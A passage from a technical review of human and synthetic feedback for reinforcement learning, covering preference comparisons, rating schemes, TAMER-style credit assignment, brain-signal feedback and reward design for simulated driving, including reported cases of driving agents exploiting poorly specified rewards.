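| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The fractions for running are high after one round only because the learner with the true reward had also made little progress. People taught better than the program while the body was still flailing. The two then taught about equally well until the labels stopped, after which the learners taught by people fell behind those taught by the program.

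Metcalf and colleagues conclude that comparisons become harder for people as the behavior approaches the goal. Individual mistakes probably don't explain this, because a majority vote among 50 people removes most of them. The vote doesn't remove mistakes that people share, such as failing to see a small difference in posture. For example, the body that people taught to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once, which a viewer could easily miss. The test also favors the program, because its labels come from the same formula that measures the result.

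The share of labels on which people and the program agreed poorly predicted how well the learner did. Training only on pairs where the human raters largely agreed with one another didn't help much either. Synthetic labels therefore seem a reasonable substitute for human ones early in training, but they overstate how well a learner can eventually do with human labels. Language models already write fluently before preference training, so their raters may face the harder kind of comparison from the start.

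### Time, effort and errors

Clip length affects how much the learner gains from a rater's time. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and that beyond a certain length, judging time rose in proportion to clip length. The learner gained more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. They therefore aimed for the shortest clips for which judging time was proportional to length.

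Comparisons can take longer than the three to five seconds in that study. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), three people made 2,000 comparisons of two-second driving clips in about ten hours. That is about 18 seconds per comparison, or about 200 an hour, compared with 720 to 1,200 an hour at three to five seconds each.

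Rating one clip at a time halves the viewing. In White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, people sorted single clips into classes such as "bad", "ok" and "good". The reward model gives each clip a score R between 0 and 1, and boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, B₂ and so on up to 1 divide this range into classes. The probability that a person puts the clip in class i is proportional to

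$$e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only for the class whose two boundaries R lies between, so that class becomes the most likely. A larger k means a more consistent rater. The boundaries are set so that the reward model puts the same share of clips in each class as the person did, which lets the method adapt to strict and generous raters.

One of the researchers then rated clips of the running robot HalfCheetah on scales with two to eight classes, with three runs per scale. Scales with three to seven classes worked better than those with two or eight. A seven-class rating can carry up to 2.8 bits, while a comparison can carry at most one, but an eighth class apparently made the ratings less accurate. Participants in the study found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing.

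Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. The two findings are compatible if people can rate consistently with a few named classes but not on an open numerical scale. However, the evidence for the best number of classes is weak because it comes from one rater who knew the method.

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that people mislabel 5% to 10% of pairs of game clips. Under the noise formula, each label therefore carries at most 0.53 to 0.71 bits, compared with 0.36 for a label from InstructGPT's labelers. At 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour, the total is at most 380 to 860 bits, which is consistent with the study's estimate of a few hundred bits per person per hour.

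Ibarz and colleagues considered even that rate inefficient and let their agents learn from recorded human play first. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The recordings helped most in games where an agent rarely finds a reward by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone.

### Matching a button press to an action

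When a teacher reacts live, the software has to work out which action each signal refers to. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) tested the best-known method, TAMER, with people who pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. Like the later DQN-TAMER, TAMER learns to predict the trainer's response to each action, Ĥ(s, a), but it chooses actions using only that prediction. It does not add up future rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. It also ignores silence, because a trainer who presses nothing may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

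To handle reaction time, TAMER assumes a probability density f for the delay between an action and the key press. Suppose a press arrives now, and a certain action began tᵢ seconds ago and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds ago. The credit for that action is the probability that the trainer was responding to it:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

In Mountain Car, a game in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, each action lasted about 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

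A flat window is a crude model of human reactions. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) recommend a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then falls off slowly. They matched it to a psychologist's measurements of how long people took to search a display and press a button, and they suggest calibrating it to each trainer with a short reaction test.

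Once it has the credits, the algorithm can use them in two ways. TAMER adjusts its predictions to reduce the first of these errors for a signal h, and Deep TAMER reduces the second:

$$\Big(h-\sum_i c_i\,\hat H(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2 \qquad\qquad \sum_i c_i\,\big(h-\hat H(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$$

If the signal is +1 and two actions have equal credit, predictions of 2 and 0 satisfy the first formula perfectly because their average is 1, while the second formula pulls both predictions toward 1. *Deep TAMER* (2017) argues that the second is closer to what people mean, since they respond to particular actions and not to an average of several. Deep TAMER also stores each signal and learns from it many times, so it learns more from rare feedback. It uses a neural network because, as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* notes, TAMER's linear model could not handle environments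 as complex as Atari games.

TAMER learned quickly but did not reach the highest scores. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, where each action takes more than a second, so the credit assignment problem does not arise. By the third game, it cleared an average of 66 lines, while the best of the other methods in the comparison cleared five. After thousands of games, some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the player any further.

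In Mountain Car, 19 people trained agents for 20 attempts at a time. The researchers compared these agents with a standard learning algorithm tuned to do well over 20 attempts. On average, the human-trained agents were ahead for the first five attempts and about level afterwards. Agents taught by the five best trainers stayed ahead throughout, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the algorithm.

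In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, thirteen people wore an armband that detected muscle activity, a common way to control artificial limbs. They tensed a forearm whenever a simulated robot bent its right elbow, and with the other hand pressed keys to reward or punish the movements of its left elbow. The muscle signal lagged the robot's movement by 660 milliseconds. The key presses may well have come later, because they required judging a movement, not just following it. This suggests that the window for Mountain Car was too short.

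Deep TAMER applies each feedback signal to the actions taken between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. For a car that takes ten actions a second, this spreads each signal over 38 actions, whereas the Mountain Car window covers four. A wide window is more likely to include the action the teacher was responding to, but gives that action a smaller share of the credit.

In the muscle-signal study, some participants gave more than 400 rewards and punishments in a session of about five minutes, or more than one per second. Participants who gave the most feedback tended to get the most accurate robots. They gave noticeably less feedback whenever the robot's target moved and they had to adjust their own arm. A driving teacher who has to stay ready to take the wheel may similarly give less feedback at the moments that matter most.

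Some signals refer to actions that haven't happened yet, and none of these windows account for them. Knox and colleagues describe an experiment in a simulated kitchen where people could direct a reward at a particular object. Fifteen of 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray that the agent had not yet touched, apparently to encourage it to pick the object up. Someone training a car to drive might likewise press "bad" because the car is heading for a cyclist. The algorithm would then apply the penalty to the last few steering movements, which is useful only if they put the car on that course.

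Knox and colleagues also expected trainers to raise their standards as a learner improves, so that the same action earns less praise later. They had not tested this, but pointed to Cobot, a program that took part in an online community and learned from its users' reactions. Cobot received less and less feedback even as it learned what people liked. They recommended algorithms that give recent feedback more weight than old feedback.

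### Continuous scores

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced the buttons with a continuous scale. The teacher moves a mouse pointer up and down to show how well the agent is doing, and the software reads a score at every decision and adds it to the reward from the game. The system assumes a fixed delay instead of spreading credit over a window of time, shifting all scores back by one second in two maze games and by two seconds in a bowling game. The researchers chose these delays by trying the system themselves.

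Fifty adults with no experience of the tasks each gave ten minutes of feedback per game. In one maze game the agent had to find a treasure, and in the other it had to catch a moving opponent. While a person taught, a neural network learned to predict that person's scores, and it then replaced the person for another ten minutes. The baseline was the same learning algorithm without a human teacher.

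In the maze games, human feedback raised the success rate by up to 30%, and agents matched the unaided algorithm in half the training time. In bowling, it helped only slightly. This fits the reward structures, since bowling gives points after every roll, while the maze games subtract the same amount for every step until the agent reaches its target. A dense human score adds much more when the game's own reward gives little information along the way. The taught agents also learned to explore the maze sooner, although the others caught up by the end.

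Zhang and colleagues also compared their system with a version of Deep TAMER they had adapted to these games. Averaged over all 50 teachers, the success rate with continuous scores was up to 40 percentage points higher. However, Deep TAMER doesn't use the game's reward, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from replacing buttons with a continuous scale.

The teachers differed a great deal. Before the experiment, they took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes. The 15 people with the best results trained better agents, which came close to agents trained on a carefully designed dense reward with no noise or delay. Fast reactions were linked to better results in the chasing game, where a late score is most likely to land on the wrong action. (The paper gives the overall correlation between test ranking and agent performance as 7.522, which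 must be a misprint, since a correlation cannot exceed 1.)

### Signals from the brain

Even hovering a mouse takes attention, but a person's brain reacts to a surprising event without deliberate effort, so brain recordings might provide dense feedback from someone who is simply watching. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and can time a response to within milliseconds. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood flow by shining infrared light through the forehead. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but blood flow takes several seconds to change.

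*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classifiers could identify the quality of an agent's behavior from five to seven seconds of a person's brain activity, recorded with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). The 25 participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. While they watched, the software sometimes made the agent start to fail partway through an attempt.

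The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 67% for two levels of quality and 46% for three. Guessing would give roughly 50% and 33% if all levels were equally common. Classifiers trained on other people's recordings needed a small sample from each new person to work well. This calibration raised the scores by 17% for two levels and 41% for three. The study did not train an agent on the decoded signals, so the gain in learning is unknown.

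As a rough estimate, each reading of such a signal would carry about 0.09 bits if the 67% were an accuracy and both levels were equally common. An hour contains between 514 and 720 readings, or about 45 to 60 bits. The true figure would be lower because successive readings largely repeat each other: an agent that had started to fail kept failing until the end of the attempt. A person comparing short clips supplies several hundred bits an hour, but a person comparing long written answers supplies only about eight. Even a signal this noisy might therefore add useful information for language models, if it could be decoded equally well while people read.

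The delay is a more serious problem for driving. Blood flow responds five to seven seconds after the event, and in that time a car at 50 kilometers an hour travels 70 to 100 meters and takes 50 to 70 actions. EEG avoids this delay. Zhuang and colleagues used it to record people in a virtual-reality driving simulator as they followed a car that braked without warning. The researchers kept data from only 20 of the 32 people they recruited, because the rest had motion sickness or didn't engage enough with the task. An unexpected event typically produces a peak in the EEG 300 to 500 milliseconds later, and this peak was much larger when participants had to brake themselves than when the software braked for them.

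The researchers divided the recordings into strong and weak brain responses and trained a small network to predict from the camera images which kind would occur. The network was right 82% of the time. No person was connected to the car during reinforcement learning. At every step, the car lost up to one point, in proportion to the network's predicted probability of a strong response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and received smaller rewards and penalties for its speed and following distance.

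The table shows driving scores out of 100, which combine the distance covered with a penalty for collisions. The researchers trained each version five times, and the second number in each cell is the spread.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Imitation of human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| With a reward model from 2,000 human comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
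| With predicted brain responses | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

In the braking task, the brain signal's improvement over plain reinforcement learning is too large to be due to chance, but its 13-point lead over human comparisons could be, given five runs and spreads of 31 and 39. The left-turn results are also too close to separate the brain signal from either plain reinforcement learning or human comparisons.

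An accuracy of 82% on evenly divided data corresponds to about 0.32 bits per prediction, and each prediction is about whether a scene would provoke a strong response, not how well the car is driving. The predictions can still help because they warn of danger before a collision, whereas the 100-point penalty comes too late to show which earlier action was at fault. But the study did not test a simple hand-written warning, such as a penalty whenever the brake lights ahead come on, so it is unclear whether the brain recordings were needed or any early warning would have worked as well.

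The method also saved little human time. For the braking task, 20 participants each completed four sessions of about six minutes, a total of eight hours, not counting the time to fit 64 electrodes to each head. The 2,000 comparisons took ten hours. Zhuang and colleagues note that their network works only for the scenario it was trained on, so a new traffic situation would require new recordings.

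## Driving experiments

The car that learned from predicted brain responses also had a written reward, a formula that engineers fix in advance and software applies at every step. Most research on reinforcement learning for driving uses only a written reward. The formula needs no human time once it is finished, so a car can practice for simulated decades, but any mistake in the formula affects all of that practice. Human feedback is much scarcer. Researchers have collected it as takeovers, continuous scores and comparisons of drives, almost always in simulators.

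### What a written reward contains

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. They used self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the moving vehicles and learn from interacting with each other. The software scored each car ten times a second. The table gives the main terms of the score at their highest weights, where v is speed in meters per second.

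| Event | When it counts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | About every five seconds | +0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the road edge | On contact | −(1 + 0.1v) |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | On crossing | −1 |
| Harsh acceleration, braking or cornering | Every step | −0.01 |
| Driving one meter off the lane's center | Every step | −0.0024 |
| Moving along the lane | Every step | +0.00025 |

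Because the rewards and penalties are on one scale, their weights determine the tradeoffs. A collision at 10 meters per second subtracts two points, as does 20 seconds of harsh acceleration, while reaching eight waypoints adds two. The researchers drew most of the weights at random for each car and gave them to the network as inputs, so the traffic included both careful and reckless drivers.

Training took eight to ten days on a single graphics processor, during which one network gathered 57 years of driving experience and a simpler, faster one gathered 630. Both scored about 30 out of 100 on a standard set of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. An earlier self-play system, Gigaflow, scored 93 with much the same reward, but its network was about ten times larger and had trained on CARLA's own maps, so the reward alone can't explain the gap.

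The reward formula did cause some of the failures. The cars lost a point for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars avoided the penalty by swerving around it into the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues found this in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward did not.

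The reward had no term for stop signs because the map didn't distinguish them from yield signs. The cars generally stopped when they had to give way and otherwise drove through. In 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

### Rewards that favor a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for faults in the reward functions of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They judged that 13 of the reward functions included shaping. Some gave cars reward for staying in the middle of the lane or overtaking, and others penalized lane changes. The behavior these encourage is usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

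Shaping can speed up learning but lower the best result the car can reach, and a designer who sees only the faster progress may not notice the loss. In one of the papers, a car in a racing game earned less reward for driving away from the center of the track. Its developers acknowledged that this kept it from finding the best racing line. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to avoid this problem, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail had such a guarantee.

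They also devised a simple test comparing two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the first a higher total reward.

The reward published with CARLA is one of the seven. It gives one point per meter and 0.05 points for each kilometer per hour of added speed. It subtracts up to two points for leaving the lane and 0.00002 points for a collision that does maximum damage. On a one-kilometer route, a car that reaches 60 kilometers per hour and crashes halfway earns 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points. The parked car earns nothing, and a completed drive earns 1,003.

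For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk the formula tolerates. If G is the total reward of a drive, setting off is worth as much as staying parked when the share of drives that succeed is

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

The stricter of the two rewards gives about −31 for success, −120 for staying parked and −2,342 for a crash, so p is 0.96, or about 25 successes per crash. (The paper prints −516 for the crash, but its value of p requires −2,342.) Each route is only 40 meters long, so driving scores better on average than staying parked if the car covers more than about one kilometer per crash. The paper roughly estimates that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States crash 2,000 times less often than that.

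A developer might object to a heavy collision penalty because simulated crashes do no damage and the penalty can teach a beginner never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy penalty can have this effect. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. Raising the penalty gradually keeps early learning fast without leaving a dangerous reward in place at the end.

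Tuning the reward by trial and error makes such faults harder to find. All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. This can fit the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, so a different algorithm or a longer run may exploit it in new ways. Tuning also takes engineers' time, which papers on driving seldom include when they compare learning speeds.

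### Learning from takeovers

A safety driver's takeover can serve as feedback without a formula for good driving. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), from the British company Wayve, used takeovers to train a real car to follow a lane with a single camera. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took control. The car started with a randomly initialized network and learned the task in a handful of attempts, with all training done on board.

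This reward also increases with each meter driven, so an interrupted drive gets more reward than staying parked. This does little harm when the safety driver is alert, because the drive ends in a takeover rather than a crash. However, the reward uses only the time of the takeover from the driver's feedback, which can carry up to 5.9 bits in a one-minute drive, and discards everything the driver did afterwards.

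Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use the driver's actions too. Their method, proxy value propagation, adapts algorithms such as the DQN, which estimate future reward Q(s, a). Since there is no reward here, Q stands for the person's approval. During a takeover the person's action a_h controls the car, and the software also records the action a_n that the policy would have taken. Training raises the value of the first toward 1 and lowers the value of the second toward −1 by reducing

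$$\big(Q(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2$$

Most steps involve no takeover and have no label. For every step the car makes, from state s to state s′, the algorithm therefore also reduces

$$\Big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)^2$$

This is the standard update for such algorithms, but without the reward. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the person's action in some state has a value of 1. The value of the action that brought the car to that state then moves toward 0.99, and the value of the action nine steps before that moves toward 0.90. The labels spread backward in this way to parts of the drive where nobody intervened.

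Peng and colleagues tried a more obvious approach, giving the car a reward of 1 for every step under human control, but the car learned to misbehave so that the person would keep taking over. They also couldn't give the overridden action a reward of −1 in the usual way, because the car never carried it out and the algorithm has no next state from which to calculate the action's value.

The experiments tested the method with real people in several simulators. The table shows the results in MetaDrive, where the car had to get through heavy traffic and the person took over with a keyboard. SAC, TD3 and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the simulator's reward function. HACO and Intervention Weighted Regression are earlier methods that learn from takeovers.

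| Method | Training steps | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,760 | 82% |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 70% |
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 0 | 24,340 | 69% |
| Imitation of recorded driving | – | 30,000 | – | 7% |
| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 14% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 47% |
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% |
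| The same, plus the written reward | 40,000 | 12,800 | 30 | 76% |

The main gain is in speed. The car taught by takeovers needed a twenty-fifth as many steps as SAC and had far fewer crashes. Its success rate was not clearly different, since the two rates were 86% and 82% and SAC's varied by 18 percentage points between runs. At the reported pace of 37,000 steps in about an hour, the person watched for 65 minutes and steered for 24 of them. A million steps at that pace would take 27 hours, although a simulator without a human driver can run much faster.

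The method also needed less than half an hour of training in CARLA, where it reached a success rate of 73%, while PPO and TD3 never completed a route in a million steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, it needed 16 minutes of training, and the person steered for only 1,200 of the 20,000 steps. Peng and colleagues report the best version saved during each run, so all of these results look somewhat better than those of a typical version would.

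Adding a written reward to human takeovers lowered the success rate in both MetaDrive and CARLA. In CARLA, it fell from 73% to 47%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the written reward conflicted with what the person wanted. They ran the combination fewer times than the main method, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there is no sign that the denser reward helped.

As a car improves, people take over less often, so the algorithm draws half of each training batch from the steps under human control. Without this rule, success in CARLA was 33%. With a policy that chose actions partly at random, success was 20%, even though the person had to steer for nearly twice as many steps. People reported that this car weaved and was tiring to correct.

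### Turning one takeover into several preferences

A driver who needs time to recognize a mistake takes over late. Proxy value propagation doesn't account for this delay. Its −1 labels start when the driver takes control, so the actions that caused the problem a moment earlier aren't labeled −1. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, address the delay by helping the driver look ahead.

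Once a second, the software predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, assuming the car repeats its current action, and draws the path on the screen. A person who sees the path run into another vehicle can take over before the car gets there. This prevents crashes, but the car then rarely enters dangerous states, so it gets few corrections in them.

The algorithm fills the gap with the predicted states. When a person takes over, it assumes that the person's action a_h would be better than the car's action a_n not only now but also in the next few predicted states. Each of these assumptions becomes a preference label, and training reduces

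$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid s)\big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid and β is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, where each action's score is the logarithm of its probability under the policy. The policy also learns to imitate the person's actions directly.

The extra labels contain no new information from the person. They are right only if the correction still applies a short while later, as steering left probably does after a tenth of a second, and this becomes less reliable further ahead. In MetaDrive, success was highest when the algorithm extended each correction over four predicted steps, or four-tenths of a second, and it eventually fell with longer horizons. Corrections to written answers can't be extended this way, because the word that corrects one position in a sentence is almost never the right word for the next four.

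Cai and colleagues compared nine methods with real people in MetaDrive. Seven trained with a person in the loop for 10,000 steps, about a quarter of what Peng and colleagues had used. The other two imitated 20,000 recorded steps. Predictive preference learning reached a success rate of 76% after 12 minutes, with the person in control for 29% of the steps. Proxy value propagation reached 46%, with the person in control for 49%. Thrifty-DAgger, in which the car signals for help when it needs it, reached 45%. Straightforward imitation of the recorded steps never succeeded.

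The other four rivals with a person in the loop reached between 1% and 36%.

The display could explain part of this lead, since earlier warnings help people teach better. A test that replaced the person with a trained policy separates the display's effect from that of the preference labels. The car succeeded in 81% of its test drives with the labels and 42% with imitation of the corrections alone, so nearly half of the success depended on the labels. The predictions didn't need to be exact, since the car still succeeded in 78% of drives when they came from a simple physical model that treated all other traffic as stationary.

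Both methods assume that the person drives well. Peng and colleagues found that poor human driving damages learning, and neither method can recognize it.

### Scores from the back seat

A passenger can score the driving continuously without taking over. *ReNeg and Backseat Driver* (Beck, Papakipos and Littman, 2019) collected such scores for one hour of driving in a simulator. A person did all the driving so that the learning system never had to make dangerous mistakes. The driver kept to the lane for 20 minutes and spent the other 40 swerving from side to side or drifting to the edge of the road and coming back, which provided examples of errors and recoveries.

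The researchers first considered a slider for the scores but found it unintuitive. When a car heading off the road starts to turn back, for instance, the score has to jump from very bad to good. They used a second steering wheel motion instead: the critic turned a wheel to the left if the car should have been steering further left, and by more if the error was larger. If c is the size and direction of this correction, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the score is

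$$f = \begin{cases} 1 - |c| & \text{if the correction and the car's steering point the same way} \\ -|c| & \text{if they point in opposite directions}\end{cases}$$

When a car steers left, a correction of 0.3 to the left means it steered too weakly and gives a score of 0.7, while a correction of 0.3 to the right gives −0.3. Corrections of up to about five degrees in either direction count as agreement. All 20 minutes of good driving automatically received a score of 1.

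The network learned to predict a steering angle from the camera image. For a demonstrated angle θ and a predicted angle θ̂, training reduced

$$f\,(\theta - \hat\theta)^2$$

A positive score pulls the prediction toward what the driver did, and a negative score pushes it away, which can be in the wrong direction. For example, if the right angle was +1, the driver steered to −1 and got a negative score, and the network predicts −2, training moves the prediction further from +1. A corrected angle would avoid this problem, but Beck and colleagues point out that people find it hard to name the right angle when their steering has no effect on the car.

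Over three training runs with eight test drives each, the car trained on scores lasted more than 1.5 times as long before crashing or leaving the road as a car that imitated only the positively scored actions. The negative examples seem to have helped. But the scores required a critic as well as a driver, so the comparison is not equal in human time. The study doesn't show whether the critic's time would have been better spent recording more good driving.

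The researchers also varied richness by reducing every score to +1 or −1. At the original learning rate, the car trained on these binary scores lasted about 30 seconds, while the car trained on graded scores lasted about six. Rounding makes most scores larger, which makes the training steps larger too. At a higher learning rate, graded scores did better than binary scores had at the original rate. But the researchers did not report results for binary scores at the higher rates, so the advantage of the extra detail is unproven.

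### Choosing which drives to compare

Comparing drives is easier for a person than scoring them or steering, but each comparison yields at most one bit of information. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2017) tried to learn as much as possible from each comparison. They assumed that a person's reward for a drive is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars, with unknown weights. The software keeps a set of weightings consistent with the person's answers so far, then designs two short simulated drives for which either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weightings as possible.

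If eight weightings are equally likely and the person never errs, a pair of drives that splits the weightings four to four yields one bit, so three such pairs are enough to find the right weighting. A pair that splits them seven to one yields only 0.54 bits on average. In the simulated tests, comparisons chosen this way recovered the weights faster than random ones.

A comparison with an uncertain answer is useful only if the answer depends on the weights. When two drives are almost identical, each answer also has a 50% chance, but the person is guessing, so the label gives no information about the weights. The method also depends on the list of features, so if the list omits how smoothly the car brakes, no number of comparisons will teach the car to brake smoothly. Neural reward models avoid this restriction but usually need many more labels. For example, the driving study with brain signals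 trained its comparison model on 2,000 labels.

### Preferences without people

Recent driving papers use the word "preference" for labels that come from a formula. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, trained a network that receives camera and laser images and chooses among 8,192 possible paths for the next four seconds. In the first stage, the network learned to favor paths that were both similar to a recorded human drive and safe according to a simulator. The second stage used pairs of paths, but no person compared them. The simulator rated each path from 0 to 1 with

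$$\text{no collision} \times \text{on the road} \times \frac{5 \times \text{progress} + 5 \times \text{time to collision} + 2 \times \text{comfort}}{12}$$

A path with a progress score of 0.8 and full marks for everything else gets 0.92, while a path that leaves the road gets 0. The preferred path in each pair was the one with the best combination of this score and similarity to the human drive.

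The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) as the score of path a instead of a separate reward model, where π is the policy being trained and π₀ is a fixed reference policy. It puts the scores of the preferred and rejected paths into the Bradley–Terry formula, so training raises the probability of the preferred path relative to the rejected one.

The choice of rejected path mattered more than the use of preferences itself. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, the network scored 88.8 out of 100 before the second stage, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. Pairing the best path with the worst raised the network's score to 89.3. The score rose to 90.0 when the rejected path was instead the one closest to the human drive among those with a safety score below 0.3. The network probably already ranked the worst path last, so it learned little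 from rejecting that path. A path that looks human but clips a curb is more informative to reject.

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels paths individually instead of comparing them in pairs. It takes the quarter of candidate paths most like the human drive and scores each with a similar formula. Paths above one threshold count as good and those below a lower one as bad. Training raises the probability of each good path and lowers that of each bad one, relative to the average for the paths in between. This method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, comes from language models, where it lets developers train on a thumbs up or down for a single answer.

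This second stage raised the NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6. The result doesn't show that unpaired labels are better than pairs, because Chen and colleagues didn't train the same network on pairs, and their comparison omits the score of 90.0 that Shang and colleagues had reported. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the network learned from the numerical scores too in both versions of the second stage, and changing how it did so accounted for 0.6 of the 1.3 points.

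In both studies, the labels come from a written reward formula and carry over its omissions, so neither study shows how fast a car learns from human preferences. In both, the benchmark also grades the finished network with that formula, which favors networks trained on it. Because other vehicles in NAVSIM don't react to the car, a path that would force another driver to brake may score better or worse than it should.

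### Half an hour of human driving

A small amount of human driving data can make up for much of what a simple reward leaves out. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave simulated cars one point for reaching the destination, minus one for a collision or leaving the road, and nothing else. Under this reward, a car that arrives safely in reverse scores as well as one that drives normally. Gigaflow's reward had used nine separately tuned terms to get natural driving.

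The researchers instead took human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, an existing collection of recorded traffic scenes, and trained a small network to imitate it. This network, the anchor, then stayed fixed while the cars learned by self-play. At every state they visited, the cars paid a penalty for differing from it:

$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

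τ is the anchor, π is the policy in training, and λ sets the penalty's strength. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when τ and π assign the same probabilities to every action and grows as their probabilities diverge. The penalty resembles the KL penalty in language model training, but here it supplies a dense signal about normal driving, while the sparse reward covers safety and arrival.

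The table shows results on 10,000 new traffic scenes, in which the other road users replayed recorded human movements. The imitation method is SMART, a leading network for modeling traffic.

| Human driving used | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: leaving the road | Imitation: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
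| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | – | 1.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of imitation with 52 days of data. More driving data brought no clear further gain. The cars left the road more often than cars trained without human data, which offsets part of the improvement. They also drove less hurriedly, taking 64 steps per trip instead of 38, and left more room for others.

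Half an hour of human driving, at ten actions per second, contains 18,000 demonstrated actions. The cars trained on these and on 20 billion steps of self-play (about 63 years of driving), which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. So little human data was enough because it only had to show which of many safe ways of driving people use, not how to avoid a crash. Cornelisse and colleagues tested the cars only against recorded movements and simple simulated drivers, so they don't yet know how well the cars would drive among people who react to them.

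### Comparing signals at equal human time

No study here trains the same car on takeovers, continuous scores and human comparisons with an equal amount of human time for each. Cai and colleagues come close to equal time, but every human-in-the-loop method they compare against learns from takeovers or from help that the car requests. Cornelisse and colleagues give self-play and imitation the same amount of human driving data, so their experiment compares two uses of one signal. The brain-signal study spent roughly similar amounts of time on recordings and comparisons, but its results varied too much to show whether either worked better.

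The amount of feedback would differ greatly in such a test. Predictive preference learning needed 12 minutes, during which the person controlled the car for about 2,900 steps. If the software sampled a critic's scores twice a second, as in the back-seat study, it would collect 1,440 scores in the same time. Someone comparing two-second clips at the pace of the brain-signal study would finish about 40 comparisons.

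## Language model experiments with denser rewards

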